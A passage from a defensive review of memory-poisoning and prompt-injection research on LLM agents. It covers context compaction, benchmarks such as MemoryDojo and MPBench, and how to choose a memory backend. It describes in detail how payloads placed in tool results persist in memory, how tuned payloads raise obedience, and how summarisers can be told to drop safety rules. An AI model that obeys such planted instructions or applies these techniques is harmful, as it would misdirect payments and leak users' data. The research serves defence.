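Many current agents use compaction instead of truncation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes a wide range of designs: one agent crashes when the window is full, another keeps the first and the most recent tool results, and several have a model write a summary. OpenClaw keeps the recent turns and folds older ones into a running summary, according to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex prompts a model for a "handoff summary for another LLM" that should cover the remaining steps and any constraints or user preferences; *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt.

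Under this design, a payload no longer has a fixed lifetime. The first compaction may remove it, or the summariser may keep it long after truncation would have removed the original. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary builds on the previous one and can only discard more. Once a payload or a user's rule has been dropped, it therefore stays lost unless the agent reads the source again.

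The summary's placement also matters. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and in Codex, and each time the program inserted the summary as a user message. A stranger's text that first arrived as a tool result can therefore return in a user message.

Hermes puts a notice before its summaries telling the agent to treat them as background, not as active instructions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) quotes this notice and gives a reason for it. In tests without an attacker, 35 runs failed for reasons other than a faulty scenario, and in 29 of them the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary.

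### Injected text in summaries

Fei and colleagues ran simulated banking, travel and office tasks with Progent, a defence that uses the user's request to decide which actions the agent may take. In one example, the user asks what she spent in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't require one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's next request and allows the payment.

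After compaction, the attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it, so the defence had lost nearly all of its effect. With Claude Code's default prompt, the attacker's account number remained in 26 of 40 banking summaries. Adding harmless tool calls before or after the injected text didn't keep it out of the summaries.

The summariser in these runs was GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. Newer models handle injected text differently. With the same Claude Code prompt, GPT-5.6-Luna still kept the account number in 39 banking summaries, but Progent never allowed a payment to that account. Fei and colleagues attribute most of such differences to warnings in the summary. Across their tests, when the summary kept the identifier, Progent's policy named the attacker in 349 of 536 cases without words such as "suspicious" or "injection", and in only 7 of 230 cases with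 them.

Such warnings don't help much against false information that contains no instruction. In another test, the user had already given the right account for the rent when they asked the agent to pay, and the attacker's notice only stated a different one. Even with recent, stronger models as summarisers, Progent accepted the attacker's account in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on which model wrote the policy. It never accepted that account when it worked from the user's own words.

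Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do if it judges by text alone. Let $p_L$ be the rate at which it accepts a value from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the rate for a forged one. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the attacker imitates a real notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept the real notice and the imitation equally often, however good its summariser is.

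These attacks aimed to trigger a single payment soon, whereas a Trojan Hippo payload is a standing rule that takes effect when a particular topic comes up. A summariser that concentrates on the current task may be more likely to drop such a rule. Yang, He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how an agent stored its experience. Their attack succeeded about 77% of the time with raw history, about 12% when a model first wrote reflections on it, and 3% to 15% when a model refined it into lessons. However, Unit 42's travel assistant showed that an attacker can get a standing instruction into a summary by addressing the summariser directly. None of these studies measured how often a dormant rule survives the compaction of a full window.

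### Safety rules in summaries

Chen's main test used summaries instead of truncation, and violations rose from 0% to 30% on average. With summaries, the rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. No model broke the rule when the summary kept it.

Most of the difference between models came from how they summarised rather than how they behaved as agents. In a smaller test with 15 cases per combination, GLM broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's.

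The 30% may overstate the problem in products, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Products may allow much more space, but long-running agents also compact repeatedly. When Chen tested repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

The summary prompt may matter too. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares a prompt from Anthropic, which has no separate section for constraints, with one from the agent Pi, which does. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) argues that a summariser will compress safety rules as much as everything else if nothing marks them as safety rules.

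An attacker can cause more violations by telling the summariser to leave the rules out. Chen tried several wordings on three models and kept the most effective one for each. Violations reached 100% with DeepSeek, 85% with GLM and 65% with Claude. The same long document without any instruction to the summariser produced violations in 40% of Claude's cases, so the best wording added 25 percentage points. Chen emphasises a rise from 0% to 65% for Claude, but the 0% comes from a different wording of the attack.

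To fix this, Fei and colleagues stop using the summary as evidence of what the user wants. The agent still reads it, but Progent receives the user's own messages, which the program authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged across each compaction. In 40 attacked runs with this arrangement, the agent completed none of the attacker's actions. The method can't settle cases where the user leaves the decisive detail to a document, such as asking the agent to pay whatever account a bill names. The program then has to determine whether the bill came from a trusted source.

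## At which step between storage and action do memory systems differ?

Most memory systems store an injected payload almost every time. They differ more in how often they return it to the agent and how often the agent then obeys it. The most detailed evidence comes from MemoryDojo, a benchmark in which Yang and colleagues ran the same attacks against five memory systems and measured each step separately.

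The ranking of the systems changed with the test conditions. With one model and an empty memory, a system called Letta was the most vulnerable, but after about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack on Letta never succeeded.

### How MemoryDojo measures each step

MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that one agent carries out in order. The tasks cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task is a separate session, but changes to files and accounts carry over. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed ones, but with a long history of harmless conversations loaded into memory first.

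In most of the tests, the attacker places the payload at the end of one tool result in the first session and does nothing afterwards. The attacker's goals are simple, such as a $10 transfer to their account, a particular email, or a recommendation for a certain hotel. When a session ends, the memory system receives a record of it that includes the tool results, so the payload can reach memory even if the agent never repeats it.

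Yang and colleagues first check whether memory contains any trace of the payload after that session. A language model judges this, counting reworded versions and fragments as well as exact copies. They then measure the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns such a trace, and the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted (the later-task reach).

The reported "attack success rate" measures immediate success, which involves no memory because the agent obeys the payload in the same session in which it first reads it.

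The table shows the single-domain results for GPT-5.6-Luna, in percent. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary payloads and the second for payloads that another model tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Returned in later sessions | Obeyed when returned | Later-task reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 → 97.85 | 89.84 → 93.37 | 23.39 → 47.13 | 21.02 → 44.01 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 → 100.00 | 33.43 → 30.61 | 23.21 → 30.41 | 7.76 → 9.31 |
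| Letta | 98.92 → 95.70 | 64.88 → 72.21 | 23.59 → 64.06 | 15.30 → 46.26 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 → 77.42 | 56.70 → 71.65 | 13.93 → 29.33 | 7.90 → 21.02 |
| Memora | 97.85 → 98.92 | 86.18 → 92.81 | 23.65 → 32.07 | 20.38 → 29.76 |

The reach is the product of the two columns before it. For A-MEM and ordinary payloads,

$$0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.210,$$

or 21.0%. Storage isn't a third factor, because the "returned" column already includes runs where the system stored nothing. The product matches the reported reach for all five systems, before and after tuning. If agents had often done what the attacker wanted without getting the payload back from memory, the reach would have been higher than the product.

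### Where each system loses the payload

Mem0 loses payloads mainly at the extraction step. Once stored, a payload appears to have been retrieved in about 93% of later sessions (56.70 / 60.75). This estimate is rough because long trajectories contribute more sessions than short ones.

Graphiti stored almost every payload but returned a trace of them in only a third of later sessions. It keeps the text of each session as an "episode" and also extracts facts about how people and things are related. A search returns the facts without the episode. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode contained the payload word for word, but the returned facts did not include it.

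If Graphiti had returned payloads as often as A-MEM did, and the agent had still obeyed them at the same rate, Graphiti's reach would have been about 20.9%, almost exactly A-MEM's figure. Graphiti's advantage over A-MEM therefore comes entirely from retrieval. Mem0's advantage comes about equally from returning payloads less often and from the agent obeying returned payloads less often. Mem0's reach would have been 12.5% with A-MEM's return rate, and 13.3% if the agent had obeyed returned payloads at the same rate as with A-MEM.

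A-MEM and Memora give the agent more of the original text. A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the wording, and Memora can add the source episode to the facts it retrieves. The extra text probably helps an agent that needs details, but it also delivers the payload intact.

Letta combines two searches with "core memory", a set of text blocks that it includes in every session. The agent reads core memory as it would a tool-written list, but in this setup a background process updates it. With ordinary payloads, the attack affected at least one later task in 16.67% of Letta's runs, and it affected 15.30% of all later tasks. These figures are close, so the agent must have obeyed the payload in most later tasks of the affected runs. With A-MEM, the attack affected 45.70% of runs but only 21.02% of tasks, so its effects were spread more thinly across runs.

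Storage rates are also high outside these packages. *Hidden in Memory* reports that attackers could get false memories about the user stored in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6.

### What tuning the payload changes

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to reword the payloads and tested the new versions in a separate simulated environment with different tasks and tools. They gave the model feedback on whether each failed payload was lost in storage, did not appear in the search results, or reached an agent that ignored it.

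This tripled Letta's reach from 15.30% to 46.26%. The return rate rose by only seven points, but the rate at which the agent obeyed the payload rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. In the other systems, too, the obedience rate grew by a larger factor than the return rate. Most of them already stored and returned payloads often, so a better attacker could gain the most by getting the agent to obey them.

Tuning lowered immediate success from 23.12% to 4.30% with Graphiti and from 20.97% to 9.68% with Mem0, although reach went up in both. The optimiser selected payloads by what happened in later sessions, so their immediate effect did not count. A security test that ends with the first session would have rated the tuned payloads as less dangerous than the ordinary ones.

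The stronger attack also interfered more with legitimate work. With Letta, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly fell from 69.46% to 53.67%, a drop that a user might notice.

### How copies and links bring a payload back

All five systems showed both persistence, where the original entry comes back, and propagation, where later sessions copy the payload into other entries. With tuned payloads, the sessions where the payload came back included a later copy 37% of the time for Graphiti and up to 63% for A-MEM, which was 15 to 31 percentage points more often than with ordinary payloads. Copies usually came back with the original. In Letta, 52.93% of these sessions contained both and only 0.59% contained a copy alone.

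Deleting only the original entry from A-MEM would therefore have left a copy in most of the sessions where the tuned payload came back.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies make a rule look like an established practice, which would explain why obedience and propagation rose together. Obedience could also increase propagation, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed. One could test this by deleting the copies after every session and seeing whether obedience falls.

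The benchmark probably understates copying in some products. It leaves retrieved memories out of the session record so that the memory system doesn't save them again. A product that saves the full context would save a retrieved payload again even if the agent ignored it.

A payload can also come back through a link from a harmless entry (indirect retrieval). In one Memora run, the search found 12 facts, none of which contained the payload. Memora then followed links from those facts to seven episodes, and one of them was the poisoned session. A filter that checked only the 12 facts would have missed the payload, so a filter needs to check the final text that goes to the agent.

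### What happens when memory is already full of conversations

In the single-domain runs, the payload entered an empty memory. To test whether a user's earlier conversations would crowd it out, Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 conversations, or about 500 messages, before the first task. They ran each mixed trajectory with all four attacker goals, for 124 runs per system. The table shows the results, in percent, alongside those for the same trajectories without the earlier conversations.

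| Memory system | Returned: no history → history | Later-task reach: no history → history | Runs affected at least once: no history → history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 → 37.98 | 8.24 → 4.66 | 46.77 → 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 → 5.32 | 2.73 → 1.54 | 25.00 → 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 → 7.94 | 14.29 → 0.00 | 37.90 → 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 → 19.38 | 6.43 → 2.58 | 32.26 → 21.77 |
| Memora | 74.42 → 44.18 | 8.44 → 5.32 | 60.48 → 45.16 |

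Letta went from the highest reach to zero. On a like-for-like comparison, the drop is from 14.29% to zero. Its 46.26% from the single-domain test is not comparable, because those trajectories were shorter and every task was in the attacker's chosen domain.

Storage hardly changed. Letta still kept some trace of the payload in 95.97% of runs, but it retrieved one in only about 206 of some 2,600 later sessions, and the agent obeyed in none of them. Yang and colleagues think the existing conversations affected what Letta promoted to core memory and how it summarised new material. A payload outside core memory reaches the agent only if a search retrieves it, like any other old text.

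A smaller test supports the same conclusion. When the payload arrived halfway through a single-domain trajectory, after the agent had completed some tasks, Letta's reach fell from 46.26% to 6.65%. A-MEM's fell less, from 44.01% to 31.91%, and Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

An attacker who tuned payloads against a populated Letta store might do much better than zero. The optimiser tested every payload on an agent with an empty memory, so it never had to find wording that would displace existing entries from core memory.

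Memora returned the payload less often with the history than without it, yet the attack still affected 45.16% of runs. The attack's reach was lower, at 5.32%, because reach counts every later task. The number of affected runs matters more for a payload that steals money or private data, since one success may be enough, but reach is probably the better measure for a payload that biases recommendations.

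Graphiti also remained useful despite its low reach. At the end of each of these runs, the agent answered a question about the old conversations. It answered 70.16% of these questions correctly with Graphiti, 76.86% with A-MEM and 75.00% with Memora, although Graphiti's reach was about a third of the others'.

In the mixed trajectories, whether the agent obeyed a payload also depended heavily on the subject. Without the history, Letta returned payloads almost as often in unrelated domains (54.96%) as in the attacker's own (57.78%), but the agent obeyed 65.87% of the time within the attacker's domain and 11.59% outside it. A payload can therefore appear in every session and still fail in most of them, because a bank transfer is irrelevant when the agent is booking a hotel.

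### How the order changes with the model

Yang and colleagues reused the tuned payloads with three other models, without tuning them again. In each test, the same model ran both the agent and the memory system. These are the later-task reaches in the single-domain test, in percent:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.01 | 23.98 | 28.91 | 33.85 |
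| Graphiti | 9.31 | 0.28 | 3.10 | 2.12 |
| Letta | 46.26 | 4.94 | 35.26 | 15.09 |
| Mem0 | 21.02 | 1.97 | 16.22 | 6.63 |
| Memora | 29.76 | 48.66 | 38.79 | 31.73 |

The most vulnerable system was Letta with one model, Memora with two and A-MEM with the fourth. Graphiti was the least vulnerable and Mem0 the second least with all four models, so the evidence for their rankings is stronger than for any claim about which system is most vulnerable. But the payloads were tuned for GPT-5.6-Luna, so the results for the other models may understate what an attacker could achieve.

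A high return rate didn't guarantee a high reach. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned a trace in every later session, but the agent obeyed only 15.09% of the time.

Immediate success was an equally poor predictor of later-task reach. GPT-5.4-mini followed the payload's instructions on first reading in 48% to 72% of runs, far more often than the other models. But its later-task reach was the lowest of the four models on every system except Memora, where it was the highest.

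### Why Mem0 looks safer here than in Trojan Hippo

Mem0 is the only system tested in both MemoryDojo and Trojan Hippo. In the Trojan Hippo test, attacks on Mem0 succeeded in 80% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 85% with GPT-5-mini. MemoryDojo reports a reach of 7.90% for Mem0, or 21.02% after tuning.

Much of the gap comes from what the two tests count. Trojan Hippo has one trigger session, which always brings up the subject that activates the payload, while MemoryDojo counts every later task. For example, a hypothetical payload that works whenever the user mentions tax, and never otherwise, would score 100% on Trojan Hippo. If one task in ten concerned tax, it would score 10% on MemoryDojo.

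The share of runs affected at least once is a fairer comparison. For Mem0 this was 14.52% with ordinary payloads and 39.78% with tuned ones, so a large difference remains. The two papers used different models and put the attacker in different positions. Trojan Hippo's search tried its emails on the same assistant that it later tested, while MemoryDojo's optimiser worked with other tasks and tools. The Mem0 settings also differed in how new facts affected old ones and in how many facts were retrieved. These differences don't make either result wrong, but neither number is a general success rate for Mem0.

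MemoryDojo also can't confirm the rest of the Trojan Hippo comparison, because it doesn't include a plain RAG store, a list the agent writes by tool call, or a sliding window. Letta's core memory and A-MEM's notes share features with these designs, but each is part of a larger system. The five systems also return different amounts of text, from five notes in A-MEM to 20 facts in Mem0, so the results compare whole systems.

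### Automatic reading and reading on demand

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, to compare Hermes, which loads its memory automatically, with OpenClaw, which has to search its memory. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B.

In MPBench, the attack wrote its instruction to memory in 66.67% of cases with Hermes and 34.25% with OpenClaw. The overall "attack success rate" of 50.46% is the average of these two figures, so it measures only writes to memory. When the instruction was in memory, it influenced a later session in 64.70% of cases with Hermes and 17.40% with OpenClaw.

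The two agents therefore differed more after the write than during it. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five attack types that apply to both agents, then averaging, gives an end-to-end rate of about 44% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Automatic loading is a plausible explanation, but MPBench doesn't record whether OpenClaw found the entry and ignored it or never searched. With two agents and one model, the comparison also can't separate the effect of loading from that of the agents' other differences.

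One difference is how readily the agents write to memory. In one type of attack, a document presents a false claim as ordinary knowledge, for example that re-entering a password on a certain website is standard procedure for WiFi. Hermes stored such claims in 64.50% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.33%. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's more permissive instructions about what to remember.

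In OpenClaw, the payloads that were easiest to store were often not the most effective afterwards. Instructions set to trigger when the user said something like "yes" got into memory 67.89% of the time, but only 13.79% of those entries affected a later session. Direct commands to remember something got into memory 18.25% of the time, and 44.23% of those entries affected a later session. The overall rates of affecting a later session were therefore almost equal, at about 9% and 8%.

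The disguised claims are also harder to stop before they reach memory. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to defend against prompt injection. The best one, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of attacks that contained explicit signs of an instruction and 42.50% of those that didn't.

### Rates that leave out the payloads an agent never stored

A success rate can look high because it covers only attacks that passed an earlier step. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, each with two models. In one case, an imported note contains an instruction to use a different payee in future expense summaries. The note then disappears, and in a new session the user asks for an ordinary summary.

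The paper's main result is that agents followed the attacker's rule in 59.38% to 76.39% of cases. This applies only to rules that the agent had retained. The paper also gives the number of exposures, from which one can calculate the overall rate, shown here in percent:

| Agent and model | Rule retained | Followed if retained | Retained and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
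| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 76.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 59.4 | 49.5 |

With GPT-5, Claude Code is about five points safer than OpenClaw overall. The difference is 12.5 points among retained rules alone, but Claude Code retained more of them.

The retention rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the test can prompt the agent once more if it doesn't save the rule. The two agents also carried different files into the second session, and Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to memory alone.

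The attacks were hard to notice. In 55.71% of cases with a retained rule, averaged over the four combinations, the agent followed the attacker but still completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. For example, an expense summary can be complete and look normal but name the wrong payee.

In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues put up to four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the final task. The share of retained rules that the agent followed fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some attacks failed with no sessions in between but succeeded after four, so a single failed trigger doesn't show that a stored rule is harmless.

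### Notes, conversation history and skills

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Sleeper Attack, covers the designs missing from MemoryDojo in a different form. It compares conversation history, notes and skills across seven models. The agent writes the notes by tool call, and its instructions are to read all of them at the start of each request. This is close to explicit tool memory, except that the agent also has to make a call to read the notes. Skills are reusable guides to particular kinds of task, which the agent can read and edit.

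There were three types of attack. The first plants an instruction for the agent to follow later. The second plants an instruction that makes the agent ask the user for a missing detail before acting. The third changes a stored fact, such as a product number, so that the agent carries out a legitimate request on the wrong thing. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the seven models. In the bottom row, the attacker tries to make the agent act during the first request.

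| Where the payload waits | Instruction | Instruction that needs a detail from the user | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 27.0 | 25.7 | 68.9 |
| Notes | 32.4 | 31.5 | 40.7 |
| Skills | 39.2 | 39.0 | 58.8 |
| No wait | 8.8 | 0.5 | 14.1 |

Planted instructions worked best in skills, and false facts worked best in the conversation history. An agent opens a skill to find out what to do, so it may be more likely to follow an instruction there. A false fact can work without the agent following a planted instruction, because the agent does what the user asked but uses the wrong value.

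The write rates support this. With a planted instruction, the agent called the tool to update its notes in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4% of runs, or about 39% of those with a write. With false facts in skills, the agent wrote less often, in 65.6% of runs, but about 90% of those writes led to a successful attack.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With planted instructions, Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable through notes, at 80.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable through skills, at 92.6%, compared with 25.3% through notes. GPT-5.4 never followed an instruction left in the conversation history, but followed those in notes or skills in about 35% of cases.

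These comparisons don't isolate the effect of memory. Li and colleagues wrote a separate attack template for each combination of attack and storage type, so part of a difference may come from a better template. In the main test, the second request came in the same session as the first, so the original text may still have been in the context window even when the payload was in notes or skills.

Some failed attacks were retried in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 41.0% of the instructions saved in notes worked the first time, and the total rose to 85.6% after one more request in a new session. For skills, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. The difference is presumably because the agent rereads all its notes in a new session but opens only the skills it needs.

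Adding interactions between the attack and the final request weakened attacks through stored text less than attacks through conversation history. Li and colleagues tested false facts with Qwen3.5-Plus, making the final request anywhere from directly after the attack to 20 interactions later. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for conversation history, but only from 49.3% to 42.7% for notes and from 68.5% to 63.1% for skills.

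Testing with a weak model can make a memory system look safer than it is. The small model Qwen3-4B used a false fact from its conversation history in 88.0% of cases and one from its notes in 1.3%. The rate for notes was higher in larger models of the same family, reaching 18.7% with Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues suggest that the small models weren't good at saving and retrieving notes. If so, upgrading the model could make the same memory design more dangerous.

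## Which kind of memory should a developer choose?

A developer has to choose a memory backend and a defence together, because some defences can't be enforced on some backends. How much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness also depends on users' tasks. In the Trojan Hippo tests, RAG that stored only the user's own messages did best for users who handle a lot of email. RAG that stopped writing to memory once the agent had read untrusted text did best for users who often come back to the agent's earlier suggestions.

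### Seven tasks and three kinds of user

Piet and colleagues tested the agent on seven types of task, without any attack, and scored each type separately. They also defined three deployment profiles, which are guesses at how much each task type matters to a certain kind of user. The profile columns show these weights in percent.

| Task | Example | Recall-focused | Balanced | Email-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
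| Recall what the user said | Put her manager's name in a draft | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Recall what the agent said | Name the plant it recommended | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Recall something from a session in which the agent read the inbox | The budget she mentioned for an event | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Reply to an email without using memory | "Sounds good, see you at 4pm" | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Reply with something stored during an inbox session | Her usual consulting rate | 4 | 8 | 12 |
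| Reply with something stored in an earlier session without untrusted text | The hours she has studied | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Recall something after about a million tokens of other text | Her team's time zone | 45 | 40 | 30 |

Piet and colleagues call the profiles plausible scenarios and say they aren't based on data. They looked for data to use. One candidate was a benchmark of questions about past chats, but its mix of questions reflects what its designers wanted to test. Another was a collection of office email in which about 38% of messages got a reply, but the people in it were writing to each other without an assistant. No public log shows what people ask an email agent with memory to do, so a developer who has such a log should replace the profiles' weights with weights based on that log.

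### The weighted scores

The weighted utility of a pairing is

$$U = \sum_s w_s u_s$$

where $w_s$ is the weight of task type $s$ and $u_s$ is the share of those tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, RAG that stored only user messages scored 100% on six types and 25% on recalling what the agent had said. In the balanced profile that gives

$$0.92 \times 100 + 0.08 \times 25 = 94.$$

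When writes stopped after untrusted input, RAG scored 95% on recalling what the agent had said, zero on the two types that need something stored during an inbox session, and 100% on the other four:

$$0.08 \times 95 + 0.18 \times 0 + 0.74 \times 100 = 81.6.$$

The order reverses in the recall-focused profile, where storing only user messages gets 86.5 and stopping writes gets 91.1. The next table applies the same calculation to other pairings with Gemini. Under taint labels, the program marks memories from sessions that included untrusted text and blocks sending in any session that retrieves a marked memory or reads the inbox.

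| Backend and defence | Recall-focused | Balanced | Email-heavy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, only user messages stored | 86.5 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 5% |
| RAG, writes stopped after untrusted input | 91.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 5% |
| RAG, taint labels | 90.1 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 0% |
| Mem0, only user messages stored | 62.8 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 10% |
| Mem0, writes stopped after untrusted input | 78.1 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 5% |
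| Tool-written list, writes stopped after untrusted input | 63.4 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 0% |
| Sliding window, only user messages stored | 41.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 5% |

Piet and colleagues reach the same recommendations for RAG. They explain the reversal by saying that long recall dominates the recall-focused profile, but that can't be the reason, because RAG scored 100% on long recall under both defences. The weight on the agent's own suggestions causes it. Storing only user messages costs 70 more points on that task than stopping writes does, while stopping writes costs 100 points on each of the two inbox-session tasks. Storing only user messages is therefore better when

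$$70\, w_{\text{agent}} < 100\, (w_{\text{inbox recall}} + w_{\text{inbox reply}}).$$

So it wins unless users ask for the agent's old suggestions more than about 1.4 times as often as they need something stored during an inbox session. A developer can estimate that ratio from a modest sample of requests, without having to choose the other weights.

Every score is a multiple of 5, which suggests 20 tasks of each type. A gap of four or five points in the weighted total could therefore easily come from chance results on a few tasks. But the reversal also appears with GPT-5-mini, where storing only user messages leads 89.2 to 82.5 in the balanced profile and trails 79.4 to 92.2 in the recall-focused one.

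The scores for taint labels are probably too high. Piet and colleagues define replies that use something from an earlier session as requiring the agent to read the inbox and then send, which the labels should block. They predicted that this task would fail, but RAG with labels scored 100% on it. Perhaps the agent could send these replies without opening the inbox in the same session. If all these replies had failed, the balanced score would be 69.6 instead of 83.6.

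A weighted average can also hide a task that never works. RAG with writes stopped scores 91.1 in the recall-focused profile, although users can never retrieve anything they said while the agent was going through their mail. So the developer should first rule out any pairing that breaks a task the product needs, then compare averages.

### Is RAG itself the better choice?

RAG beats the sliding window by 40 points in the balanced profile when both store only user messages. All 40 come from long recall, where the window scored zero because it had already dropped the fact. Without that task, and with the other weights scaled up to 100%, each backend scores

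$$\frac{54}{0.6} = 90.$$

They would tie under any other weights too, because their scores with Gemini are identical on the remaining six task types. With GPT-5-mini, the window scores slightly higher, 86.7 to 85.3.

RAG and the sliding window don't differ in security either. When only user messages were stored, the attack succeeded in 5% of cases on both backends with Gemini and in none with GPT-5-mini. The preference for RAG therefore depends on long recall, which has the largest weight in every profile. These results don't support that preference for an agent that handles one project for a few weeks and never needs anything older than its window. RAG may still be cheaper to run, since the model doesn't have to process the whole history at every turn.

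RAG's lead over Mem0 holds up better. Without long recall, RAG still leads 90 to about 81 in the balanced profile with only user messages stored. But Mem0 is just one extraction package, tested in its default settings, and MemoryDojo found large differences between packages.

### Five questions to ask

These questions follow the steps of an attack and the tasks a memory has to support. The answers about utility come from the Trojan Hippo measurements. The advice on shared stores and user approval is inference from how the attacks work.

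1. Does the agent read text that outsiders can write? Emails, web pages and shared files all count, and so do articles the user pastes in and prompts that a link has filled in for her. If the true answer is no, the developer can choose by how well each backend remembers, but few agents qualify.
2. Can the agent send data or spend money? Opening a web address counts as sending, because the address can carry data. If the agent can do any of this, a program outside the model should control the action, with taint labels or by asking the user to approve the recipient. An agent that can't send is much harder to steal from, though a planted memory can still distort its answers.
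3. How long must it remember? A window is enough if everything the user needs stays inside it. Beyond that, RAG has the best measured utility.
4. Must users be able to read and correct what the agent stores? A tool-written list makes this easiest, at a price. Without any defence, the list averaged 74% over the seven tasks with Gemini, against 99% for RAG. Storing only user messages isn't an option here, but the developer can stop writes after untrusted input, use labels, or have the user confirm each entry.
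5. Who shares the store? If several people can write to it, one of them may be the attacker, and storing only user messages then stores the attack. Separate stores should come first, with a reviewer for anything that everyone shares.

### A private note-taker

Suppose an app takes dictated notes and answers questions about them. It has no inbox or web access, can't send anything, and keeps a separate store for each user. Attackers have few ways in, so the developer is mostly choosing between recall and readability. Without a defence, Gemini recalled what the user had said in 100% of cases with RAG and 80% with the list. It recalled what the agent had said in 95% of cases with RAG and 55% with the list. RAG is the better default if the user has years of notes. The list makes sense if the user wants a short profile they can check.

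This is an inference, since every agent in the Trojan Hippo test had email tools. It also depends on the app taking in no outside text and having no way to send data out. If she pastes in an article, her message contains a stranger's text, and a rule that treats user messages as trusted will store it. If the app displays images from web addresses in the agent's replies, it can send data out that way, as Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT showed.

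### An email assistant

An email assistant reads strangers' text and sends messages, so it needs protection both when it writes to memory and when it acts. RAG that stores only user messages is the best-supported starting point, scoring 94.0 in the balanced profile and 89.5 in the email-heavy one. Its main drawback is that the agent forgets its own suggestions. The app could offer a button that saves a reply the user likes, after showing her exactly what it will store. No study here tested such a button, and it would also save any payload in the reply.

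The 5% success rate is one success in 20 cases, and 20 cases are too few to rely on for an assistant that handles tax returns or medical letters. I expect most developers will also want a check on sending, and labels provide one that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Piet and colleagues' policy blocks the send unless a person intervenes, so the agent could write the draft, show the recipient's address clearly and leave the user to press send. This should recover many of the blocked tasks, which Piet and colleagues scored as failures, but they didn't measure how well users check the address.

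Labels also interact with the way a backend reads memory. The tool-written list comes back in full, so a single labelled entry blocks sending in every later session until someone removes it. RAG returns eight chunks per search. If a tenth of the store is labelled and the returned chunks are a random sample, the chance that a search returns no labelled chunk is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%,$$

and if 30% of the store is labelled, it is about 6%. New entries written in a blocked session get the label too, so an assistant that reads mail every day could end up asking for approval almost every time. A developer should test labels on a store that has been in use for months.

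### A shared support agent

A company's support agent talks to thousands of customers, any of whom may be hostile, and it may be able to issue refunds. The Trojan Hippo numbers don't apply here, because the attacker can type directly to the agent. The closest evidence comes from the MINJA and MemPoison attacks on shared memories.

A customer-support agent should keep a separate store for each customer and keep shared company knowledge in a document library that only staff can edit. If the agent learns something useful from a conversation, an employee can review the text before it goes into the library. A support case is often short enough for a sliding window, and the customer's past cases can sit in a RAG store that no other customer's session can search. The refund tool should check in ordinary code that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is within a limit. These recommendations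 are inferred from the attacks, since none of the comparisons covers such an agent. This design would also let customers poison their own records, which matters if the agent relies on a stored claim such as "this customer is entitled to a full refund".

### What security bodies and memory providers advise

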